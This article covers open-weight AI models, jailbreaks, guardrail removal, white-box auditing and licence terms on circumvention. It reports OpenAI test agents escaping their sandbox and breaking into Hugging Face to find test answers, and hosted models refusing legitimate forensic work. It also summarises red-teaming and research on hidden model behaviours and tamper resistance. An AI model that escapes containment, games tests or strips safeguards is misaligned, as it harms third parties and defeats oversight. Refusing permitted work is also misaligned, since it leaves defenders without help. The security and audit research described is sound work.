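# Jailbreaking and security testing as a reason to run open-weight AI models

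## Open weights, guardrails and the right to run a model

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that other people can download and run it. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. Most developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons. Security researchers download open-weight models partly to find out how those refusals fail, and partly because a model on their own machines may handle attack code that commercial services reject. Both practices are contentious because anyone else with the same file can find and use the weaknesses that a researcher can, and the developer cannot recall the file.

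### What a download contains

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, divides a model into its architecture (the design of the computation), its parameters and the inference code that runs it. The weights are the learned parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Together, the architecture and weights turn an input into an output. Someone who has all three parts can run the model without contacting the developer.

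*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) details the advantages of running a model locally. The user can keep the same version for as long as they like, keep sensitive data private, and fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) without restriction. The fixed version is especially useful to testers, because a provider can change a hosted model between two runs of the same test, after which the results are no longer comparable.

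Solaiman and colleagues also warn against equating release with access, because a published model is of little use to someone who cannot afford the hardware. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes of memory at the original two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes at one byte each. The one-byte version needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which hold 80 gigabytes each. At early 2025 prices of about $25,000 per processor, that came to about $200,000 before the cost of servers. A model with 8 billion parameters can run on a personal computer. Researchers between those extremes often rent cloud servers, which lowers the initial cost but puts the model on another company's hardware.

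Releasing a model's weights does not by itself make it open source. The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative adopted in 2024, reserves the phrase "Open Source weights" for parameters that come with the code that produced them and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over their software, holds that a machine learning application is free only if all its training data and the related scripts are also free, according to a statement quoted by FOSS Force. In 2025, Kooyman and Siewicz called the foundation's criteria a work in progress in *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*. With the weights alone, a tester can show that a refusal fails, but it is hard to trace the failure to the training examples behind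 it.

People can also use a model through a provider's servers instead of downloading it. This is called hosted access, and it lets the provider filter and log traffic and suspend accounts. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude are available to the public only this way. Many open-weight models are available both ways, so "testing an open-weight model" can mean testing a downloaded copy or a hosted service.

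### Which guardrails survive a download

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers build some guardrails into the weights by training the model until it tends to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters that screen inputs and outputs, staff or software that watch for misuse, and the power to close an account.

An incident in July 2026 showed that a provider's filters are separate from the model itself. AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. OpenAI said it had run the test without its "production classifiers", the filters that normally keep its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, to estimate the models' maximum capability. It could switch off those filters without retraining the models. A person who downloads a model is in much the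 same position, because the download doesn't include the provider's filters.

| Guardrail | Where it operates | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Present, but open to change by the user |
| Input and output filters | On the provider's servers | Absent, unless the user adds some |
| Logging and monitoring | On the provider's servers | Absent, unless the user or a new host adds them |
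| Account suspension | In the provider's customer records | Absent, since local use needs no account |

Downloading an open-weight model removes the provider's filters and account bans, but the model's trained refusals can survive in a weak form. People often overstate the loss. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos says of open-weight models that "those safeguards are gone", which is too strong for trained refusals. The same article describes how Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, had to defeat the guardrails of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 before the model would produce dangerous material. Mindgard called the method simple, but the exercise took a week, and for part of that time the model still declined to give help that would cause direct harm. This is Mindgard's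 account of its own work, and Moonshot had not replied to it.

The two layers also make test results harder to interpret. An interface can hide filters on top of a model, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that such filters skew the impression of how the model performs. When a hosted model declines a request, an outsider often cannot tell whether the refusal came from the weights or a filter. A local test isolates the trained guardrails, so it is poor evidence about a commercial product that runs the same weights behind filters.

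### Jailbreaks, guardrail removal and defensive work

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its guardrails are meant to prevent, without changing the weights. Guardrail removal changes the weights so that the model stops refusing. News reports tend to conflate the two, but testers learn different things from them. A jailbreak shows a flaw in the model as the developer released it, and the same input may also work on hosted copies. Removal requires access to the weights and produces an altered model that its maker can share. It shows how well the model's training holds up against someone who can edit the weights. Altered models are easy to find. CBS News counted more than 8,000 Hugging Face listings under the common name for the practice, though a count of search results is weak evidence of how many distinct or capable models there are.

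Both techniques are forms of security probing, which tests a model for ways its protections can fail.

In defensive security work, people use the model to examine something else. A clear example is the break-in at Hugging Face, where staff wanted language models to help them reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the guardrails blocked their requests for containing real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own servers. They finished in hours what they say would usually take days, and the attackers' data and the credentials in it never left the company.

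This case shows that a defender can need a local model without wanting to jailbreak one. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the local analysis ran "without safety restrictions", but Hugging Face's own account mentions neither a jailbreak nor any change to the weights of GLM-5.2. The model's trained refusals may have been weak, or forensic work may not have triggered them; Hugging Face does not say which. The company also has a commercial interest in open models, and it gives no comparison with a hosted model whose provider had agreed to the work in advance. It advises others to have a local model "vetted and ready before an incident", and the vetting is a task for people who test models.

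### The freedom to run software for any purpose

The argument that nobody should need permission for such work is older than modern AI. Richard Stallman founded the FSF in 1985 to support GNU, his project for a free operating system. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that a program must give its users to count as free software. Freedom 0 is the freedom to run the program as they wish, for any purpose. Freedom 1 is to study and change it, freedom 2 to redistribute copies, and freedom 3 to distribute modified versions. Under freedom 0, any person or organisation may run the program for their own purpose, regardless of the developer's, and need not tell the developer what they are doing.

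That definition was written with ordinary programs in mind, but one passage is closely relevant to guardrails. Under it, code that arbitrarily rejects certain inputs does not violate freedom 0, because nobody has forbidden the user to run it. The remedy is in freedoms 1 and 3, which let users remove the obstacle and share the result. By the same reasoning, a developer can train refusals into a model and still release it freely, provided that the licence lets users remove them.

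Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, draws the same line from the developer's side. Developers may decide which functions to build, but they should not use the licence to control what people do with the result. He gives several reasons:

- Enforcement depends on the state, so a condition against torture would not stop a state that tortures.
- Free licences rest on copyright, which may not stretch to conditions on use.
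- People disagree about ethics, so restrictions would multiply until a user had to check hundreds of components before each task.

He adds that freedom 0 exempts nobody from the law. Fraud with a free program is still fraud.

The open source movement adopted a similar rule for more commercial reasons. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) rules out licences that discriminate against persons or groups (criterion 5) or that stop anyone from using a program in a particular field of endeavour (criterion 6). The stated aim of criterion 6 is to keep licences from excluding businesses. The criterion does not mention security testing, but its wording is broad enough to include it.

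The Open Source AI Definition applies the principle to models, through freedoms derived from the FSF's. Users may run a system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission", study how it works, and share it. They may also modify it for any purpose, "including to change its output", which almost exactly describes removing guardrails.

The general permission in terms like these covers security testing, so testers need no special exception. A tester does not have to register, prove credentials or explain the project, and a developer cannot use the licence to turn away a critic or a competitor. But the permission applies only to the model. It does not give anyone the right to attack another person's computer with the model's help, and it does not make harmful use of the output lawful.

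### Why some developers restrict uses

Many popular models have licences that restrict behaviour, for example by prohibiting harmful content or malicious use. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) lists the Llama and Gemma families and many DeepSeek models among them. An influential template is the Responsible AI License (RAIL). The initiative behind it, Responsible AI Licenses, argues that researchers who release code, data or algorithms may have to give up control over how others apply them, which puts them in a moral dilemma and may discourage them from publishing at all. On this view, restrictions allow people to release work they would otherwise keep closed. The idea has some official support from PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, which prefers very open models whose licences rule out unethical use.

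The FSF rejects the compromise. In an April 2026 post reproduced by Tux Machines, it called RAIL licences nonfree and unethical, arguing that any restriction on use takes away freedom 0. It also described them as not very popular, but *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* reports that about 41,700 model repositories on Hugging Face carried a RAIL licence by January 2024.

The disagreement depends on two questions. The first is whether a model is enough like a program for Stallman's argument to apply. Stallman can tell developers to leave out functions they disapprove of, because a programmer writes each function on purpose. A language model acquires many abilities in training that nobody chose individually, and the refusals it is trained to give can fail to block them. A model developer therefore has a better reason than the author of a text editor to want some control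 through the licence.

An attacker can ignore a licence, while a university or a company with a legal department will usually obey it, so a broad ban may most hinder the people who test and defend systems. Hugging Face complained of a similar imbalance with hosted models, whose guardrails hindered its staff while no usage policy bound the attacker. Good measurements are lacking, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* itself calls for more research on whether such licences are effective. For security testing, the FSF's case seems the stronger one, because the burden falls on honest users. It is weaker as a general argument that developers should never try to restrict use. The wider dispute over open release, on which more than 70 companies signed a letter in July 2026, remains unresolved.

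### Questions for a tester or reviewer

Anyone planning a test, or reviewing a plan for a university or funder, has to answer several questions. Their order matters because an early answer can change or end the project.

1. **Does the test need the weights?** Hosted access is enough for some tests. Others need white-box access, which means access to a model's weights and internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs.
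2. **What does the licence allow?** It may include an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that a licence or contract makes binding. It may also contain an anti-circumvention clause, which forbids or penalises bypassing the guardrails.
3. **Which laws apply whatever the licence says?** Much depends on whether the work is good-faith research, meaning testing that aims to find and fix flaws and that avoids harm by design. A safe harbour, where one exists, is a promise or legal rule that protects such researchers from penalties.
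4. **What counts as a failure, and how will the tester measure it?** The plan should name the exact version of the model and any filters around it, so that others can repeat the test.
5. **Who should hear about a flaw, and in how much detail?** The developer can repair the next release but not the copies that people already hold.
6. **Does the benefit justify the risk of misuse?** The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm that open release adds to what people could already do without it. If that risk is too high, the reviewer should ask whether a more limited form of access would serve the same research.

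## When a security test needs the weights

A security test needs the weights when the tester must see or change something that the provider's interface does not expose. Hosted access is enough to test whether a current commercial chatbot refuses a particular request, but testing whether someone could remove a model's refusals by editing its weights requires the weights themselves. Many projects fall between these two cases, and the evidence on how much the weights help them is mixed.

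### What each form of access allows

Researchers usually classify access by how much of the system's internals the tester can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main levels. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model: the weights, the activations (intermediate values computed while processing an input) and the gradients, which measure how a small change in one value would alter the result. With white-box access, the tester can also fine-tune the model.

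Access to the training data, documentation and records of internal tests has a separate name, outside-the-box access, because a tester who has all the weights may still have none of these.

Ordinary hosted access is black-box, or grey-box if the provider returns probabilities. Hosted fine-tuning is harder to classify because it gives the tester only one white-box technique. The customer uploads training examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on its own servers, and the customer can then query the result. Casper and colleagues give OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as an early example of an interface that runs a process on a model's parameters without releasing them.

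| | Hosted access | Hosted fine-tuning | White-box access to a local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Outputs, sometimes word probabilities | Outputs before and after training | Outputs, probabilities, activations and gradients |
| Change | Inputs, and any settings the provider exposes | Behaviour, through examples the provider accepts | Inputs, weights and internal values |
| Repeat | While the provider keeps the same version and filters | While the provider keeps the base model and the training service | As long as someone keeps the file and the test set-up |
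| Keep private | The provider receives every prompt | The provider receives the prompts and the training examples | Nothing has to leave the tester's machines |

Testing a model through a fine-tuning service measures the whole service, including any screening of the uploaded examples. This suits a tester who wants to know whether a paying customer could abuse the service, but it is a poor guide to what someone could do with the same weights on a private machine, where there is no screening.

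### The argument that hosted access is not enough

Casper and colleagues argued that external audits of AI systems are weak when auditors can only query the model, known as black-box access. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They can miss jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour), and a clean result may only mean that nobody tried the right input. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw. When a black-box test does find a failure, it does little to show the developer how to fix it. The developer can train the model on the bad example, but this may not fix the underlying cause.

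With the weights, a tester can also use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which in image recognition works much better than an unguided search. Inspecting the model's internals can also support conclusions that no collection of outputs could. The paper's example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model slants its answers once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. Hosted access only lets the auditor gather answers and look for a slant, but an auditor with access to the activations, the model's internal values, can train a small classifier on them to distinguish the two kinds of user. If the classifier fails, that is evidence that the model does not represent the difference and so will not act on it.

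Fine-tuning also lets a tester check whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or only refuses to use it. Models pick up harmful abilities from internet text, and developers train them not to use those abilities, but the abilities may remain. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

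Even grey-box access can improve a measurement. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), an evaluator who can see word probabilities can estimate the spread of a model's behaviour directly, instead of sampling answers and counting them, as a black-box tester must.

The argument has weak points, some of which Casper and colleagues concede. Gradient methods are harder to apply to language models than to image models, because text comes in discrete units that cannot shift by a tiny amount. Some of the most effective attacks on language models were prompts that people wrote by hand, which doesn't require the weights. The paper also argues for giving auditors deeper access, which is a narrower proposal than publishing the weights. It describes ways for auditors to run white-box methods while the model stays on the developer's servers.

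Such arrangements are rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to leading systems as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. Researchers without a developer's invitation must therefore do white-box work mainly on open-weight models.

### Replies and newer evidence

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts a higher value on hosted queries. It calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Queries also work on any model, regardless of its design, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since their paper describes access beyond that minimum. But it means that a tester who asks for more access should explain why.

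Two later experiments tested how much the extra access helps. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it when asked. The researchers built an AI agent to investigate the models and gave it different sets of tools. White-box tools, which examine a model's internals, sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, which use only its inputs and outputs. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the target. The experiment still required access to the weights, because the researchers had to train the hidden behaviours into the models.

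Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, asked whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They simulated auditors with small neural networks and gave them access first to the model's answer, then to its raw scores or probabilities, and then to its internal layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. How much the deeper access helped depended on the task.

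- To estimate how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups, queries and computing power mattered more than access.
- To detect whether a developer had swapped in a response to a different input, access was decisive. This test used 1,500 small classifiers.
- To detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, only the first internal layer that the auditor gained was crucial. On kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on, more access did not always help, while more computing power did.

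None of these tasks was a jailbreak test, and two of the three used models far simpler than a chatbot, so the results are only indirect evidence about guardrails. Goyal and colleagues also note that a better audit method might achieve more with the same resources. Still, the finding of diminishing returns counts against the idea that an auditor should simply ask for everything. But Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

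These studies compare ways of finding something in an unmodified model. The case for using the weights still holds when the threat is a person who edits the model, because a tester has to make an edit to measure its effect.

### Why testers keep a local copy

The strongest technical reason to test with the weights is to find a model's worst-case behavior. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) explains that tests using inputs alone give only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. Its worst possible answer may be much more harmful than the worst one a tester obtains. The paper proposes also changing the weights or activations and testing the result. This measures the risk from anyone who has the weights. It may also indicate how vulnerable the model is to jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, since the success of some of these modifications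 correlated with the success of input attacks that the researchers had held back for comparison.

Downloaded models also help settle disputes over security findings, because a second team can test the identical file years later. Access to a hosted model depends on the provider and sometimes on the provider's government. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's cyber guardrails. The interruption was apparently short, because Hugging Face was using a Fable model in July. But a researcher halfway through a study of either model would still have lost access for reasons unrelated to the study.

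The inquiry into OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in shows how much control a developer can have over an outside investigation. OpenAI worked with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, on a third-party assessment. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. OpenAI later said it had deactivated and encrypted its unreleased prototype and restricted research access to it (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). There may be good security reasons for each of these limits, but together they prevent outsiders from rerunning the behaviour on the model that produced it.

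No provider can end a study that runs on the tester's own computers. Users of hosted models can lose their accounts over prompts that look malicious, and fear of suspension is one reason researchers have proposed a safe harbour.

The last reason is confidentiality. A hosted test sends every prompt to the provider, which is awkward if the prompts contain a client's records, stolen passwords or an unpublished flaw. Mari DeGrazia, who teaches digital forensics at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, considers privacy probably one of the biggest reasons to run a local model. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, she adds that local models can cost less when an analyst has a lot of data, and that they avoid providers' content restrictions and rate limits. She teaches a course on local models, so she has an interest in the argument, but she advises using both local and hosted models,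 depending on the job.

### Defences that outsiders could retest

Researchers also use open weights to develop protections. The hardest problem is tamper resistance, which means making a model's guardrails survive fine-tuning. Researchers usually measure it by counting the fine-tuning steps, or small updates to the weights, that a defence withstands, since more steps mean more work for an attacker.

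Developers often report that such defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best held for only several hundred, according to an assessment cited in *TamperBench* (2026). The researchers could discover this gap because they could run their own attacks on the protected weights.

*TamperBench* tries to make those checks routine by putting attacks and defences into a single toolkit. Its researchers applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, then measured how harmful each altered model's answers were and how capable the model remained. Capability matters because an attack that removes the refusals but wrecks the model gains the attacker very little.

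TAR and SEAM, two of the better-known defences, aim to stop fine-tuning from producing a harmful model. Both assume that an attacker has to fine-tune. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested them against attacks that don't use fine-tuning and found them vulnerable.

Even if the original claims held, they would offer only modest protection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that developers rarely run this kind of test before release. It identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer has published results of adversarial fine-tuning done before launch. For other models, the public has to rely on whoever tests the weights after release.

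So far, open testing has done more to expose weak defences than to produce strong ones. Those findings help developers decide whether a protection makes a dangerous model safe to publish, but they don't support the claim that tamper resistance already works.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a defender who needed a local model. It began on 9 July 2026 during ExploitGym, an OpenAI test of hacking ability. The models being tested found an unknown flaw in Artifactory, the package store that was their closed environment's only connection to the outside, and used it to reach the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

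Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts. Its security team cut off the agent's network access on 13 July. During the response, staff also recovered some of the agent's logs from an outside server it had used as a base, according to the company's report as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). These logs became the main evidence and recorded about 17,600 actions over four and a half days (7,677 of them on 11 July), too many to reconstruct by hand.

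The staff needed to know what the agent had reached and which credentials it had taken. Hugging Face did not at first name the hosted models that had blocked this work, but its report of 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Forlini quotes the report as saying that they "refused a large part of that work". *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT firm noze, gives Hugging Face's diagnosis that the guardrails treated analysing an exploit the same way as launching one.

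The team then ran a quantised copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with the weights stored at lower precision to take up less memory. According to noze, the model helped to decode the agent's scrambled messages, unpack the malicious code and build an interface for reading the trace. Once the team could reproduce the agent's encoding, it found four times as many stolen secrets as a plain search of the logs had. An organisation needs the full list to know which secrets to replace.

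Hugging Face's statement describes using GLM-5.2 only in the later analysis and does not name the model behind its alerts. Forlini gave GLM-5.2 a larger role, writing that the company used it to detect the attack.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face confirmed access to five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test, but found no changes to its customers' models or datasets. OpenAI has supported Hugging Face's account by confirming that it had already begun containment and forensic reconstruction with its own open-source models when the two companies' teams made contact. But noze observes that no independent forensic investigation had confirmed Hugging Face's account of the intrusion.

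### Defensive use is a separate case from jailbreaking

The episode quickly led to a broader argument about guardrails. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission".

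Hugging Face's written statement was more careful. "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," the company wrote, adding that it was passing its experience on to the providers. That caution is warranted. Attackers in other recent breaches had persuaded models that they were doing legitimate defence work, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost*. A provider that believed everyone who claimed to be a defender would help those attackers too.

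The case supports keeping a capable local model for defensive work, because running one let the staff get around the refusals and keep sensitive material in house.

The incident doesn't show that jailbreaking is beneficial, because nobody involved has described a jailbreak. The staff were studying an intrusion, and they learned nothing about how GLM-5.2's guardrails fail. The incident would be evidence for jailbreaking if the model had refused and the staff had bypassed the refusal to finish the job. The incident also doesn't show that attackers depend on jailbroken or unrestricted open models. Hugging Face first suspected one or the other, but the attacker turned out to be OpenAI's own models, running with reduced refusals for a test.

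A hosted service might also have met part of the need. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use more of its models' cyber abilities. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told CNA that this kind of controlled access was better than removing guardrails. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at SANS and co-author of a post-mortem on the attack, doubts that it is enough in an emergency. He argues that a tested local model is a fallback, unlike an exception process. Lee seems right about the emergency, since a company under attack may not have time to apply and still has to consider where its credentials go. Approved access makes more sense for planned work with less sensitive data.

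### Where hosted access is enough

A local tester who reports a 40 per cent failure rate has measured the model alone. A hosted product adds filters and instructions, so its failure rate could be far lower. Results may also differ between copies of one model. A quantised version like the one Hugging Face used is not numerically identical to the original, so a report should name the copy tested.

Many security questions can be answered without the weights. If a hospital wants to know whether the chatbot it is about to buy gives dangerous advice, it should test that chatbot with the filters on. Goyal and colleagues' result on group differences suggests that an auditor with a limited budget may do better to ask for more queries than for deeper access. The best-known finding from the Hugging Face case, that leading hosted models refused legitimate forensic work, came from ordinary use of those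 models. The staff needed GLM-5.2 only to complete the work that the hosted models had refused.

Some projects need both local weights and access to a hosted model. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open model's gradients, then transferred them to the closed models. Those models are old, so the example is weak evidence of how often such transfers succeed now. A researcher who finds a flaw in local weights has reason to suspect that related hosted systems share it, but has to test each one, with its provider's permission, before claiming that it does.

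## What open-weight licences say about bypassing guardrails

A model's licence may allow guardrail testing, forbid it or leave the matter in doubt. Several recent open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, use the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no list of banned uses. Meta's terms for the earlier Llama 4 forbid users to circumvent or remove safety measures, and some NVIDIA models have a licence that ends automatically if the user bypasses a guardrail. A court might not enforce such terms, but a university or company will want to know what it has agreed to before testing starts.

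### How to read a licence

The clause on bypassing guardrails is often outside the licence itself. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) opens by granting broad rights to use, copy, modify and distribute the model, which on their own would permit any guardrail research. But the agreement also requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, published on a separate web page, that bans circumventing safety measures. A tester therefore has to read every policy that a licence incorporates by reference.

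Meta may end the Llama 4 licence if the user breaks any term, and the user must then delete the model. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which apply to Gemma models older than Gemma 4, also require the user to delete every derivative in their possession after termination. A research group whose Gemma licence was terminated would have to delete the altered weights behind a published result, so nobody could use its copy to check the finding.

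Update clauses matter for any study that lasts for months. The American AI company Thinking Machines Lab can change the rules for its open-weight models at any time under its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, dated 15 July 2026, and anyone who keeps using a model accepts the new version. By contrast, changes to the *Responsible use guidelines* of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) do not apply retroactively to models that a user has already accessed.

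Some licences also set terms for publishing altered weights. Anyone who shares a modified Llama 4 must include Meta's licence, keep a copyright notice and display the words "Built with Llama". Google goes further with the older Gemma models and requires publishers to write its use restrictions into their own licence as an enforceable provision.

The Llama 4 licence requires users to indemnify Meta against any third-party claim related to their use or distribution of the model. A university that published a version without refusals could therefore have to pay for a lawsuit against Meta over what someone else did with that version.

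The terms also depend on where the model runs. People who use Gemma 4 through Google's AI Studio must follow the company's service terms and prohibited use policy, according to a reply to Dawid_M in *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans circumventing safety filters, for example by "manipulating the model to contravene our policies". A jailbreak test that the licence permits on a downloaded copy can therefore break Google's rules when run through AI Studio.

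Other distributors add further terms. One model's page in NVIDIA's online catalogue lists trial-service terms and NVIDIA's own model licence, and also refers users to Apache 2.0 and the Gemma terms. A model's stated licence can also change after release. The file history in MiniMax's *Update LICENSE* shows that the Chinese developer changed the one for its M2 model from MIT to a modified version. Testers should save the licence and its policies with the weights, and record the date and version of each.

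### Licences with no guardrail clause

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences were standard in software long before developers used them for models. MIT lets people deal in the software "without restriction", including modifying and publishing it. Moonshot reproduced that wording in the *Modified MIT License* for Kimi K2. Anyone who passes on a copy must keep the copyright and licence notices. Under these terms, a team can jailbreak a model, remove its refusals and publish the result without asking the developer.

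Moonshot AI has tightened its licence terms since Kimi K2, but only for businesses. The K2 licence added one paragraph to the MIT licence, requiring very large commercial users to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). The Kimi K3 licence adds a condition for companies that sell access to language models and whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $20 million over 12 months. These companies need a separate agreement before any commercial use, although purely internal use is exempt. The K3 licence expressly permits fine-tuning and other changes to the model, and its only rule about conduct is that users must obey the law.

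OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a usage policy alongside the Apache 2.0 licence, and OpenAI's help page makes the Apache permissions subject to that policy. But OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* for the smaller model is two sentences long, requires users only to comply with applicable law, and does not ban bypassing guardrails.

Google moved to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) describes the licence as an industry standard with well-understood terms for modification and reuse. Meta made a similar change in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, calling the model's licensing "markedly different from Llama".

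Meta's model card for a compressed version of Muse Glimmer, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, gives the licence as Apache 2.0 and strongly recommends adding guardrails around the model. That recommendation does not bind a tester because, as Klyman (2024) notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, model cards are not enforceable contracts and licences do not generally refer to them. However, *Meta AI*, a page by the model-hosting company Baseten, mentions a "usage policy" for Muse Glimmer as well as Apache 2.0, so a careful tester should check the download for such a policy.

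Mistral, a French developer, licenses its models under different terms. Klyman lists its Mixtral-8x7B as an Apache 2.0 release with no acceptable use policy, although Mistral's hosted services had one. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that Mistral's larger commercial models require a separate agreement. A tester therefore has to check the licence for each Mistral release. A tester also has to check the licence for GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used after its break-in, because its terms may differ from those of earlier GLM models and of Chinese rivals such as Kimi K3.

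Research-only and non-commercial licences restrict the purpose of the work or who pays for it, and they often have no list of forbidden content. One example in Klyman's study is MusicGen-Large, a music model that Meta released under the Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial licence. A university can usually test such a model freely, but it is less certain that the licence allows testing if a company funds the project or wants to use the findings in a product.

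### Llama 4 and the older Gemma models

Under item 1(h) of Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users may not "intentionally circumvent or remove" usage restrictions and other safety measures, switch on functions that Meta has disabled, or help anyone else do any of this. This anti-circumvention clause has no exception for research and applies whether or not the action causes harm.

The policy does not define "safety measures", but a tester would have a weak case for arguing that the phrase covers only filters and not refusals trained into the weights. Trained refusals are the main safety measure in a downloaded copy, so the clause would have little to apply to without them. Item 1(h) belongs to a list of ways to "violate the law or others' rights", and the word "including" before the list suggests that Meta regards circumvention itself as such a violation. That weakens another possible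 defence, that a harmless test breaks no law and violates no one's rights.

The policy does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or companies based there. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* adds that an EU resident who works directly for a company outside the EU may use the models for that work, but not for personal purposes.

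Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* is broader than Meta's clause in that it bans "attempts" to circumvent safety filters, so a failed jailbreak may count as a breach. It also forbids users to "intentionally drive" the model to act against the policy, which could include a direct request for forbidden content. It is narrower in that it mentions only "safety filters", and a refusal trained into the weights may not count as a filter.

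Gemma 4 does not have these restrictions, but the older Gemma models still do. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* has the same wording on circumvention for the company's medical models.

### Thinking Machines Lab's narrower ban

Thinking Machines Lab also bans users from trying to circumvent, disable or remove measures in the model, but only when they do so "to engage in conduct or generate or manipulate content prohibited by" its policy. The policy applies to modified versions of the weights and to systems that people build with them.

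The natural reading is that bypassing a guardrail is a breach only if the aim is something the policy already forbids. On that reading, a team could remove the model's refusals to study how its internal computations change, as long as it did not then generate forbidden content. A stricter reader could split the sentence into two bans, one on any circumvention and the other on using the model for forbidden ends. The punctuation favours the narrower reading, because a comma separates the statement of purpose from everything before it, but a careful university lawyer might still ask for confirmation.

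The policy allows for written permission, since its terms apply "unless we have otherwise agreed in writing". A tester should ask for a dated reply that names the model and the planned work.

### NVIDIA's three texts

Such terms can change quickly, as they did in NVIDIA's licences. The NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement of 28 April 2025 gave users broad rights to modify and distribute models, but all rights under the agreement would "automatically terminate" if a user were to "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a safety guardrail in the model. The clause also covered encryption, authentication and other technical limits.

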